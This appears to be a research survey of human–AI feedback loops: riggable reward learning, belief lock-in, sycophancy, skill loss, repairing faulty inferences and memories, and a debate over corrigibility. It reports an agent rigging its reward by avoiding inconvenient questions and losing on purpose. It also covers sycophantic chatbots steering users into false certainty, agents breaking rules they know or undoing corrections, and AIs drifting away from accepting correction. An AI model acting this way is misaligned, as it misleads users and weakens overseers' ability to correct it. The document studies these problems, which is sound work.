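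Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still lead to bad outcomes. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with the agent rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance that it will want white to win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

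Unriggable learning rules out the child's sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses an option that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. For every riggable process, the goals can be relabelled so that the best policy chooses such an option.

### What the teacher would have said otherwise

The proposed remedy is to base the goal on what the teacher would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must pursue whatever goal is written on a note that will be in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that note itself. If it must instead pursue the goal that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on, it gains nothing by forging a note, because the forgery isn't evidence of what that person would have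 written.

The researchers compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money was worth 10 to a banker, reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each move subtracted 0.1 from the reward. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to walk straight to the mother, and they counted her answer as correct.

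| What the parents would say | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, equally likely to be either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because only hearing it would set the agent's goal to banker. In the second, it avoided both parents and went for the money, because its goal remained half banker as long as nobody had told it to become a doctor. An assistant with the same incentive would avoid any question if it expected an inconvenient answer, and the user would never see a wrong answer that she could correct. In the third case, the agent asked the father because he was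 closer.

The remedy requires someone to choose the default policy in advance, and this choice decides whose answer counts. In the grid, the father's opinion would not matter even if he were right. The designers also have to define what "asking" and "parent" mean, and the agent has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never arose. People often discover what they want only when they see a draft they dislike, so a system that acts on what they would have said without its influence could miss their most useful corrections.

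Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". A user who corrects an assistant mid-task is modifying such a process. But rigging also requires an agent that plans ahead for the reward it will later learn. An assistant that only tries to follow the latest instruction has no such reason to steer its user.

### Counting the same evidence twice

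Feedback can also lose its independence when nobody has anything to gain. In Gemini's hunt for the TEA, an agent could mistake copies of its own guess for separate pieces of evidence. The same mistake can arise between a person and a model.

Suppose a user has made one observation that favours a claim 2 to 1. She tells an assistant, which has no evidence of its own and agrees with her. If she treats its agreement as an independent second opinion and combines it with her observation, she arrives at 4 to 1. She reports her new view, the assistant adopts it, and the next exchange takes her to 8 to 1. If each of them gave the other's opinion half weight (by halving the logarithm of the odds), her odds would level off at about 2.5 to 1, which is still too confident.

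Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed this process for a whole population. Each agent, human or AI, is trying to estimate the same number. In every round it makes a new observation with some random error and sees what certain other agents currently believe. Its confidence, measured as *precision* (one divided by the variance), follows the rule

combined precision = precision of own observations + Σ trust · (other agent's previous combined precision).

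An agent with a trust of 1 takes another's stated confidence at face value, and one with a trust of 0.1 counts only a tenth of it. The agent's estimate is the average of all these sources, weighted by precision. Agents never subtract what they contributed to someone else's belief, so they count the same evidence again when it comes back to them.

The theorem depends on the *spectral radius* of the table of trust values, which is roughly the factor by which each round of exchange multiplies the weight of beliefs already in circulation. If it is below 1, every agent's combined estimate converges to the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, the probability of this is zero for at least one agent. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for estimates based on private observations alone. Those always converge to the truth, and the proof concerns the combined estimates.)

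### A hundred people and one model

Now take n people who learn only from their own observations and from one model, which learns from all of them. Let λ₁ be the model's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the model. The spectral radius is then √(n · λ₁ · λ₂), so the estimates fail to converge to the truth when

n · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold numerically. When the product was 0.9, the group approached the truth. At 1.0, it still approached the truth but was overconfident, and at 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

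"Wrong" here means only that the estimate isn't exactly right, and the equations can also be used to calculate the size of the error. Suppose both kinds of trust are 1.1, so their product is 1.21. In the long run, an observation then counts about 2.6 times as much as one made ten rounds later. This is path dependence, because the earlier observation has more influence only from having been round the loop more often. However long the group continues, its estimate is only about as accurate as a plain average of 21 rounds of observations.

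With 100 people, 21 rounds produce 2,100 observations, and their average has a typical error about 2% as large as that of a single observation. The group's estimate ends up nearly right, but the group is far too confident in it. This becomes a serious problem if the early observations share a bias or the facts change later, because the group's confidence grows exponentially and new evidence soon has almost no effect. With full trust on both sides, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the first round or two.

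The condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. If a model averages its users, each of 100 people gets a weight of 0.01, and the product exceeds 1 only if people trust the model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. They also note that people check facts and that models gain some abilities from sources other than human opinion, both of which work against lock-in. The theorem includes neither of these forces, and how they interact with the feedback loop is an open question.

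### What the simulations and chat logs add

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 agents and an authority. The simulation covered four contested topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the agents' beliefs and gave advice, and the agents then revised their views. The range of opinion shrank on all four topics, and the groups ended up near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

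The instructions may have contributed a good deal to the agents' extreme positions. The prompt described the authority as an expert and instructed the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. The agents also received no new outside evidence. The simulation therefore shows that a group of language models can converge this way, but it doesn't test whether people would, or whether the resulting belief would be false.

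To study real use, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models on a public website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, version changes were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two.

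Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say that they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used a new version for different things. A narrower range of topics also doesn't show that people formed false beliefs, so the logs show at most a possible early sign of the process.

If the problem is double counting, one remedy is to track where each report came from. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models yes-or-no questions and reports labelled as new observations or repeats of old ones. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeats still shifted the models' answers by about as much as a move from 50% to 73%. Training that penalised any change after a repeat cut this drift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new evidence. The experiment supplied the labels, but in a real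 conversation a user seldom says that she got an idea from the assistant last week, and she may not remember it.

### An agreeable chatbot and a perfectly rational user

Qiu and colleagues' agents mistakenly treat dependent opinions as independent. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether even a user who reasons perfectly can become convinced of something false. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and tell them what they want to hear.

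The user starts out undecided between two answers. In each round, she voices one of them with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true answer, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that best supports the opinion she has just voiced, or makes one up if necessary. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

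Each fact shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5, so to become 99% sure of the false answer, she needs 12 more facts for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in less than 1% of conversations. With one that is always sycophantic, it happened in half of the simulated conversations, because she ended up believing whichever answer she leaned towards. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but fewer.

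Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps but doesn't solve the problem. When the user voices the false answer, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will choose that fact. When she voices the true answer, she hears a fact against it only 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she hears support for the false answer 40% of the time on average, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she gives the false answer a probability above about 71%, more than half of the facts she hears will support it, and the conversation will tend to make her more certain of it, even though every fact is true.

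Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often. She did much better, but when the chatbot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, she still went wrong more often than with an impartial one. Above 50%, she tended to notice the pattern and stop listening. Selectively presented facts misled her more than invented ones, probably because the selection is harder to detect.

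These results come from simulations in which the "user" is a simple probability model. They show that sycophancy is enough to produce false certainty without any faulty reasoning, but not how often people are affected. Unlike the simulated user, real users can also consult other sources.

### When the assistant returns the user's mistakes

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied real conversations between OpenAI's GPT-4o and 60 people with little experience of chatbots. They gave the participants four survival scenarios and asked them to rank items by usefulness. Each person ranked the items alone, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the rankings against those of experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top places.

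People who started with better rankings got better advice. Each 0.1 increase in the initial score was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the advice (coefficient 0.478, 95% interval 0.125 to 0.831). The initial rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items the experts had not chosen. Each additional wrong item was associated with 0.26 more wrong items in the assistant's advice (interval 0.05 to 0.48).

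The share of a user's errors that the assistant repeated also predicted the outcome. Advice that repeated all of the errors scored 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, and the user's final ranking scored 0.09 lower. The difference in advice scores is partly true by construction, since repeating a user's errors puts errors in the advice. The difference in final rankings is small but more informative.

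These correlations may have another explanation. People and GPT-4o may choose a signal mirror or a compass for the same reasons, and would then agree even if they never spoke. The study doesn't include a fresh-start test of the advice, which would ask GPT-4o for a ranking without showing it the user's. The earlier experiments with planted user errors make it likely that at least part of the effect is real.

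Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out, ask for criticism and request evidence. Neither kind of training had a detectable effect on the final rankings. The second group's training also didn't significantly reduce the share of errors that the assistant repeated, but this isn't evidence of no effect, because the data are compatible with anything from half the odds of repetition to more than double.

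The training did reduce the odds of the assistant putting a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had, to about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been. Part of that improvement may be chance, since the group with the special training started with a closer match in the order of wrong items and so had more room to improve. A change in position also doesn't necessarily make the advice good, because a useless item moved from second place to fourth is still being recommended too highly.

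### People who never see the right answer

Koyuturk and colleagues' participants didn't learn how well they had done. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested directly how much this matters. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first three of four experiments, the advisor was an AI assistant. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants still followed its advice.

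When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistants to trust. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When people didn't see the answers, the rates were 38% and 48% respectively. The researchers treat these two as equally persuasive, so people had learned nothing about an assistant's reliability from four conversations in which it was always wrong.

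Trust in the assistant also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, where everyone saw the answers, people followed an AI advisor 83% of the time and a human advisor 65% of the time.

These are strong results because the researchers assigned the assistant's accuracy at random, but the situation was unusual. They had chosen hard questions, on which students in an earlier test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. The assistant also argued for whichever side the researchers had given it, whereas ordinary assistants are usually meant to give correct answers. Someone who knows the subject well would presumably notice bad advice sooner.

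### Losing the skill to check

How much a user knows can itself depend on how she has used the assistant. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to an AI. Her skill s and the share d of tasks that she delegates both run from 0 to 1, and a is the AI's skill. They change over time as follows:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) · [ (1 − d)(1 − s) − Δ · d · s ]

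rate of change of d = κ · d(1 − d) · [ (1 − s)² − (1 − a)² ].

In the first equation, her skill grows with the tasks she does herself and fades with the tasks she delegates, and Δ sets how fast it fades. In the second, she delegates more when the AI's results are better than her own and less when they are worse, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts.

From nearly every starting point, she either becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, or delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. In dynamical systems, the set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its *basin of attraction*.

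With the paper's default values, a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the boundary between the basins is at d = 1/3 for a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI. If she starts by delegating 30% of her tasks, practice outweighs forgetting, she becomes better than the AI, and she delegates less and less. If she starts at 40%, her skill declines, the AI begins to look better than she is, and she delegates more. If she kept delegating 40%, her skill would settle at 0.43. Her skill therefore collapses because she adjusts her reliance to the results, even though each adjustment looks sensible.

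A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. With a = 0.8, the same person would end up dependent even if she began by delegating only 30%. Huang and Vishnoi also proved that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than she would have without it, even if she does better at first. This gap closes over time in the good basin but is permanent in the bad one.

These results are theorems about two equations, and no one has fitted the equations to data on people. Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which AI help improved immediate results but people then retained less or did worse without it. Those studies support the claim that delegation can reduce skill, but not the claim that there are two basins. Some of the extreme results also come from simplifying assumptions. For example, in a variant where people learn something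 from reading the AI's work, their skill in the bad outcome settles above zero.

The model measures a person's ability to do a task, and spotting someone else's mistakes may require a somewhat different skill. Still, a programmer who can no longer write a function unaided will probably find it harder to spot mistakes in one. In the recursion from the first section, this would lower *k*, the share of an error that her feedback removes. An assistant's errors could then last longer even if they became no more frequent.

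The equations also assume that she always gets an accurate score for her own work and the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi show that if she overestimates the AI, more starting points lead to dependence. As one remedy, they propose that people sharply cut their reliance whenever the AI does worse than they would have. This requires people to know when that has happened, but the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't know unless someone showed them the answers.

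## Finding and repairing the inference that went wrong

A user may know that an assistant is wrong without knowing why. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between programmers and coding agents, distinguishes corrections, which supply missing information or redirect the work, from rejections and from reports that something is broken. A rejection indicates that the agent made a mistake, but not where. Corrections don't always help either. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite being corrected, because it never checked its assumptions before editing.

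Suppose an assistant has drawn ten conclusions about a task, one of them wrong, and the user says "no" to the result. Keeping all ten preserves the error, but starting again discards the nine that were right and may repeat the mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method called LOCI (Localization Of Corrupted Inferences), which estimates which conclusions are wrong and repairs only those.

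### What the user said and what the assistant recorded

LOCI separates the conversation from the conditions the assistant inferred from it, which the paper calls *updates*. In its example, an assistant booking a flight asks what departure time works. The user answers "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant records that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. Her answer was clear and is still in the conversation, but the assistant now searches only flights that leave too early, so every flight it proposes will be wrong, however many true details she adds.

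Such mismatches also occur in agents with long-term memory. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited what two personal agents had stored. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents had recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed.

### Scoring each update

For every option the user might want, LOCI works out which updates would have to be wrong. Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight must (1) leave before 6 p.m., (2) be direct and (3) cost less than $300. The user has rejected the only flight that meets all three conditions, and three others are left:

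| Flight | Departure | Stops | Price | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 p.m. | None | $250 | Update 1 |
| B | 3 p.m. | One | $220 | Update 2 |
| C | 8 p.m. | None | $400 | Updates 1 and 3 |

Each flight gets a weight, which is a product with one factor per update. If the flight fits the update, the factor is ρ, the assumed chance that an update is right. If it conflicts, the factor is (1 − ρ) · q, where q is the chance that a mistake would have produced this particular record. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the factors are 0.9 and 0.05. If the three flights were equally likely at first, their weights are

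A: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405

B: 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405

C: 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00225

Dividing by the total turns these into probabilities b of 0.486, 0.486 and 0.027. The chance that update i is wrong is then

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over the options x that conflict with update i.

This gives about 0.51 for update 1, 0.49 for update 2 and 0.03 for update 3. The scores add up to slightly more than 1 because flight C would mean two updates were wrong.

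### Keep, check or remove

LOCI compares the highest score with two thresholds. If the score is below the lower one, the assistant keeps everything and continues. If it is above the upper one, the assistant removes the suspected update without asking the user. If it is in between, the assistant uses a turn to ask the user whether the recorded condition is right. It then moves on to the next suspected update.

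With thresholds of, for example, 0.2 and 0.8, the assistant should ask about update 1. Deleting it without asking would discard a true condition almost half the time, while the user's answer would nearly determine which flight is right. If she wants to leave before 6 p.m., only flight B is left, so update 2 was the mistake. If she doesn't, flight A becomes 95% likely. In their experiments, Morosini and colleagues chose the thresholds that had led to the fewest extra turns with other targets.

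### How well LOCI works

The first tests used 20 Questions, in which the assistant must identify a hidden animal, food, object or place from a list of 21 to 37. The researchers planted misreadings by applying the user's true answer to a different question. At the highest error rate, where each update had a 50% chance of such a misreading, LOCI ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of failed games. The best alternative did so in 62.8%. That alternative counts how many options would become possible again if the assistant removed only the update in question, so it works best when there is only one error.

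This result is less impressive than it looks because the failed games at that error rate contained an average of 2.7 wrong updates out of about five, so picking one at random succeeded 54.9% of the time. At the lowest error rate, LOCI and the counting method scored about the same (50.9% and 50.0%), though both did much better than chance (25.6%). The researchers had also set ρ to match the true error rate. When they set it as if 90% of updates were right, although the planted error rate was 50%, LOCI's score fell to 64.3%, barely above counting. Its advantage in finding errors therefore depends on knowing roughly how error-prone the assistant is.

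The next test used mistakes the model made itself. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the questions, interpreted the answers and played the user. LOCI took an average of 8.1 extra turns to recover, compared with 20.2 for the best alternative and 41.8 for starting again. Depending on the category, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns than the best alternative. Most of the saving came from the ranking, since LOCI took 12.0 turns even when it had to check every suspect inference with the user. The assumed value of ρ made little difference in this test.

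Llama did much worse when it had to find the faulty updates itself, taking 21.2 turns compared with 12.5 for LOCI under the same rule of always checking. A model that misread an answer may misread it again when it looks for the mistake. But the researchers didn't test whether a stronger model would be better at diagnosing its own errors.

Checking with the user can take more turns than it saves. In a test based on MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues about finding hotels, restaurants and attractions, always removing the most suspect condition took 2.1 turns, while the two-threshold rule took 2.6 and a restart took 3.2. When the assistant removed a correct condition, such as the hotel being in the east, it needed only one question to restore it.

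A rough calculation shows when removing an update is better than checking it. A check takes one turn. Removing an update that has probability c of being wrong adds (1 − c) · R turns on average, where R is the number of turns needed to recover a true condition. At c = 0.51, removal takes fewer turns on average if R is below about 2. R is probably that low for a departure time, because the user can simply state it again. A condition that took ten turns to work out is worth checking before it is removed.

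LOCI assumes that the assistant has a finite list of options that includes the right one, that the user clearly rejects a wrong proposal, and that she answers checks reliably. It also assumes that her preferences stay the same, because a new preference would look like an old misreading. If the flight she wants isn't on the list, LOCI will still identify some of the updates as mistaken, much as the robot arm attributed a push to the table because it had no way to represent the user's body.

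The conditions also have to be separate items that software can test and delete. In the memo example from the first section, the wrong reading of "review" affected the tone and emphasis of the whole draft, so there was no single line to remove.

### Knowing where the mistake is

The idea that finding a mistake is harder than fixing it comes from experiments with older models. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, located it correctly in only 52.9% of cases. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate errors in students' work, even when given a correct solution.

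Given the location of a mistake, the software cut PaLM 2's solution off just before the faulty step and had the model write that step again, up to eight times, until it came out differently. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the model's wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was chosen at random. PaLM 2 didn't have to understand or act on a message about its mistake, so the experiment supports removing a mistake whose location is known but doesn't test whether telling the model about it would work.

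In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested what happens when an agent is only told about the error. They collected 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, personal apps and similar tasks. In one, the agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, and the system reported success. Twelve models then took over just after such errors, with one of four levels of help. The table shows the percentage of errors the models corrected.

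| Help given | All 12 models | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 21 |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2 | 21 |
| The location of the wrong action | 2 | 27 |
| A description of the error and a repair plan | 11 | 43 |

Knowing an error's location made practically no difference for most models. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which benefited most clearly in the customer-service tasks, where it corrected 24% of errors without help and 37% when given the location. It faced only 75 of the errors, so its results aren't directly comparable with the other models'. Some errors had no possible fix, but no model ever corrected 12 of the 57 for which Dokme and colleagues had worked out a fix in advance.

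These repairs were harder than rewriting a line of reasoning, because deleting the record of a payment doesn't return the money. The agent had to find an action that would reverse the first one, and that action was in the plan.

Some repairs also didn't last. In one group of tasks, agents with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs, but later undid the correction in 13 of them. When the researchers' software made the correction, the agents undid it at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

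### Feedback that is nearly perfect

Users can usually say more than "no", so it matters how well a model can use a good explanation. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models up to ten attempts at questions in maths, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but the software masked the final answer in its explanations.

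Scores rose quickly over the first two to four attempts and then levelled off. They stayed below the researchers' estimate of what a model would score if it used all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% short of it on the 2024 AIME problems and 3% to 8% short on hard science questions. Detailed feedback still helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations, but about 47% when it was told only that its answers were wrong.

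OpenAI's o4-mini classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to *feedback resistance*, meaning that the feedback was clear and correct but the model didn't use it properly. This label can also include cases where the model understood the feedback but couldn't carry out the calculation. That may have happened on an artificial form of multiplication, where all five models stayed below 20%.

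Inability is a less convincing explanation for the multiple-choice questions, where models often returned to one or two options they had already been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence, the familiarity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps predicted which errors would persist, but none did. It helped to have the model write 25 answers and use software to discard any it had already tried. Here too, removing old mistakes with software helped in a way that telling the model about them had not.

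These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers counted only answers that were initially wrong. A user can also object to a right answer. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested chemistry models by telling them their answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22% to 32% of their correct answers and fixed only about 6% of the wrong ones. For those models, a bare "no" was close to an instruction to change the answer, and it did more harm than good.

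Results from ordinary use are more encouraging. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models could improve replies that users had objected to in real conversations, with and without the user's comment. With the comment, a large model resolved 89% of the issues and a small model resolved 53%. Without it, they resolved 70% and 26%. People who complain about a draft usually say what they dislike, and fixing it is often easier than solving an AIME problem.

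### Resetting or trimming the conversation

Other methods rebuild the context without looking for the faulty inference. *ERGO* (2025) measures how uncertain the model is about its next words and, when this uncertainty jumps, combines the user's messages into a single new prompt. This automates the advice to restate the request in a new conversation. Average performance was 56.6% higher than in ordinary multi-turn conversations. Unlike LOCI, the method doesn't need the user to reject anything, but it drops all the assistant's replies, including any useful work in them. If the model is confidently wrong, its uncertainty may not rise enough to trigger the new prompt.

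Keeping only the latest part of the conversation is simpler, but it may not remove the mistake. In a maze task, *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) gave agents good or bad examples of earlier moves. Trimming the history helped a little when the examples were good and not at all when they were bad. If an agent has already repeated its early mistakes, the history it keeps will still contain them.

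Removing a failed attempt can be better than leaving it in the record with an explanation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that had called a software tool incorrectly and received an error message. With both the failed call and the message in the context, all six became more likely to repeat the call. They repeated it word for word in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call, and the content of the error message made little difference.

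Sometimes an error comes from the model's weights, and there is nothing in the conversation to repair. This was the case for 81 trivia questions in *Not One Belief* (2026) that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, had answered wrongly twice. Asking again, up to the tenth turn, corrected three of the answers, and a fresh chat corrected none. A message containing the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on its wording.

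### Corrections that have to outlast the conversation

An assistant that will work with the same person again should apply her corrections to later tasks without a reminder. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files before finishing, that programmers had expressed by correcting coding agents. It then tested whether six models followed these preferences in new tasks that didn't mention them.

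| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A memory system (Mem0) that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a check of the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Agents ignored nearly half of the rules even when given them, so finding the right rule was evidently not the main difficulty. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The check helped, although the test was small, with 19 tasks and 29 preferences. In larger tests, where a program learned the rules from a simulated user's corrections, the full TellOnce system also had the fewest violations. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol still broke 39.2% of the applicable preferences with TellOnce, compared with 81.5% with the next best system.

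*Decision Context* (2026) reports an even larger gap between storing a correction and applying it. Its test corrects a system on one subject and checks for the corrected behaviour on another. Systems that remember facts complied 12% to 15% of the time, and systems that remember procedures complied 34% to 49% of the time. The paper's own method reached 95%, but its developers also designed the test.

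A correction may also be less effective when memory contains several copies of the mistake. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, put an outdated claim into four memory systems and later added the same verified correction to each. The model then answered 98% of questions correctly if the system had stored the old claim once, but only 64% to 68% if the system had also written six reworded copies back to memory. The copies' prominence in the search results hardly changed over 30 further searches. Looking up the claim six times without writing anything did no harm.

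This is error lock-in by the definition in the first section, because the same correction was enough when the memory had a different history. The remedy was to trace each record to its source, show the model at most one record per source, and exclude records that the correction had replaced. With one of the two models tested, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% across histories in which the old claim had gained prominence. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the filter lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it removed old information without a sound replacement.

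Repairing the stored record can work very well when the error is in one identifiable place. *StateWise* (2026) started agents with a false record and gave them four tasks in a row, clearing the conversation after each. When its method could repair the record during the first task, the agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, about the same as agents that started with a correct record (91.7%). Agents that kept the false record completed 1.0%.

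The benefit of repair was smaller in Mao, Zhao and colleagues' *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), which tested what happens when an agent saves a user's doubtful claim. One user insisted that it is never right to throw belongings away, and the agent later built a decluttering guide for somebody else around that idea. Across 16 models, answers in a new session relied on such claims in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% if it had not. In a test with one model, editing the saved note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it lowered the failure rate only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. The model had saved the claim in only about 23% of runs, so most runs probably had no note to edit.

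## The argument that a correctable agent becomes more correctable

A system is much easier to repair when it cooperates. It is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it and doesn't obstruct them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Corrigibility* (2017) that even a roughly corrigible system will help people make it more corrigible, and that its other errors will shrink along the way. If so, developers only need to get an AI's goals close enough at the start, not exactly right.

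### Four steps and a ravine

Take an assistant that writes memos and believes its user likes upbeat prose more than she does. Applied to this case, Christiano's argument goes as follows:

1. The assistant can be wrong about her taste and still know that she would want the mistake fixed.
2. It acts on what she currently wants, which includes being able to correct it.
3. It therefore helps her find its mistakes. If it helps to build a successor, it aims for one that fits her wishes, and not its own faulty picture of them.
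4. Each correction brings it closer to what she wants, so many different starting points lead to the same acceptable outcome. They form a basin of attraction.

An agent that simply pursues its own idea of what the user wants would instead build successors that also favour upbeat prose, and the distortion would persist or get worse as each generation copied the last imperfectly. Christiano is also wary of an agent that accepts correction only because doing so serves her long-term values. If it gets those values slightly wrong, it has a reason to resist her corrections.

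Christiano compares corrigible systems to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, and other systems to walkers on a balance beam. Gillen (2025) quotes this passage in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* to dispute it. Christiano called the argument informal and accepted that some small changes could still knock a system out of the ravine, and that corrigibility learned in training might fail in unfamiliar situations.

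### Knowing the wish and acting on it

The first step is the easiest to believe. Christiano points out that predicting someone would object to being misled takes much less skill than planning the deception, and that a more capable agent should predict this better. Carey's sign error shows that such knowledge may not be enough, because a system with that error could understand its user's orders perfectly and still calculate that it should ignore them.

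Christiano's design tries to avoid this kind of failure. His agent predicts how happy the user would be with each action, rather than working out her deepest goals and pursuing them. It should therefore reject a plan to mislead her, because she would dislike it. But the prediction comes from a learned model, and an agent that searches many actions for the highest predicted approval will tend to find the ones the model overrates.

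The second step doesn't follow from the agent's knowledge of what its overseer wants, since the coding agents in the TellOnce tests sometimes broke rules they knew. Christiano's agent would not do this, because it aims only for its overseer's approval, but developers would have to build an agent with that aim.

### Would the wish survive learning?

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that the wish to be corrected would last. Training reliably preserves a property when developers can measure it. For example, a model gets better at predicting text because each wrong prediction changes its weights in a helpful direction. Nobody has a comparable way to measure corrigibility, which depends on both what a system did and why. The argument therefore relies on the system monitoring itself. The system has to understand corrigibility, want it, and notice when a change threatens it, and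 learning could alter any of these.

In Byrnes's example, an AI learns how much its supervisor loves her best friend. It tends to adopt her attitudes, so it starts to care about the friend too. Then it considers what it should do if the supervisor ever tried to hurt the friend, and makes an exception for that case to its policy of always helping the supervisor. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer fully corrigible.

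Byrnes also argued that a large network can drift in so many ways that some drift is likely to go uncorrected. Rohin Shah, who defended Christiano's argument, replied that a single reason might cover every case, just as one proof shows that 1 + 1 is not 3, 4 or any other wrong number. If there are 100 kinds of drift and the system catches each one independently with a probability of 99%, it catches them all only 37% of the time, whereas a single mechanism that covers every kind could catch them all 99% of the time.

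Shah thought the story about the friend could apply to any goal. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for free. Byrnes agreed that the problem is general but said people had proposed the corrigibility argument as a solution to it.

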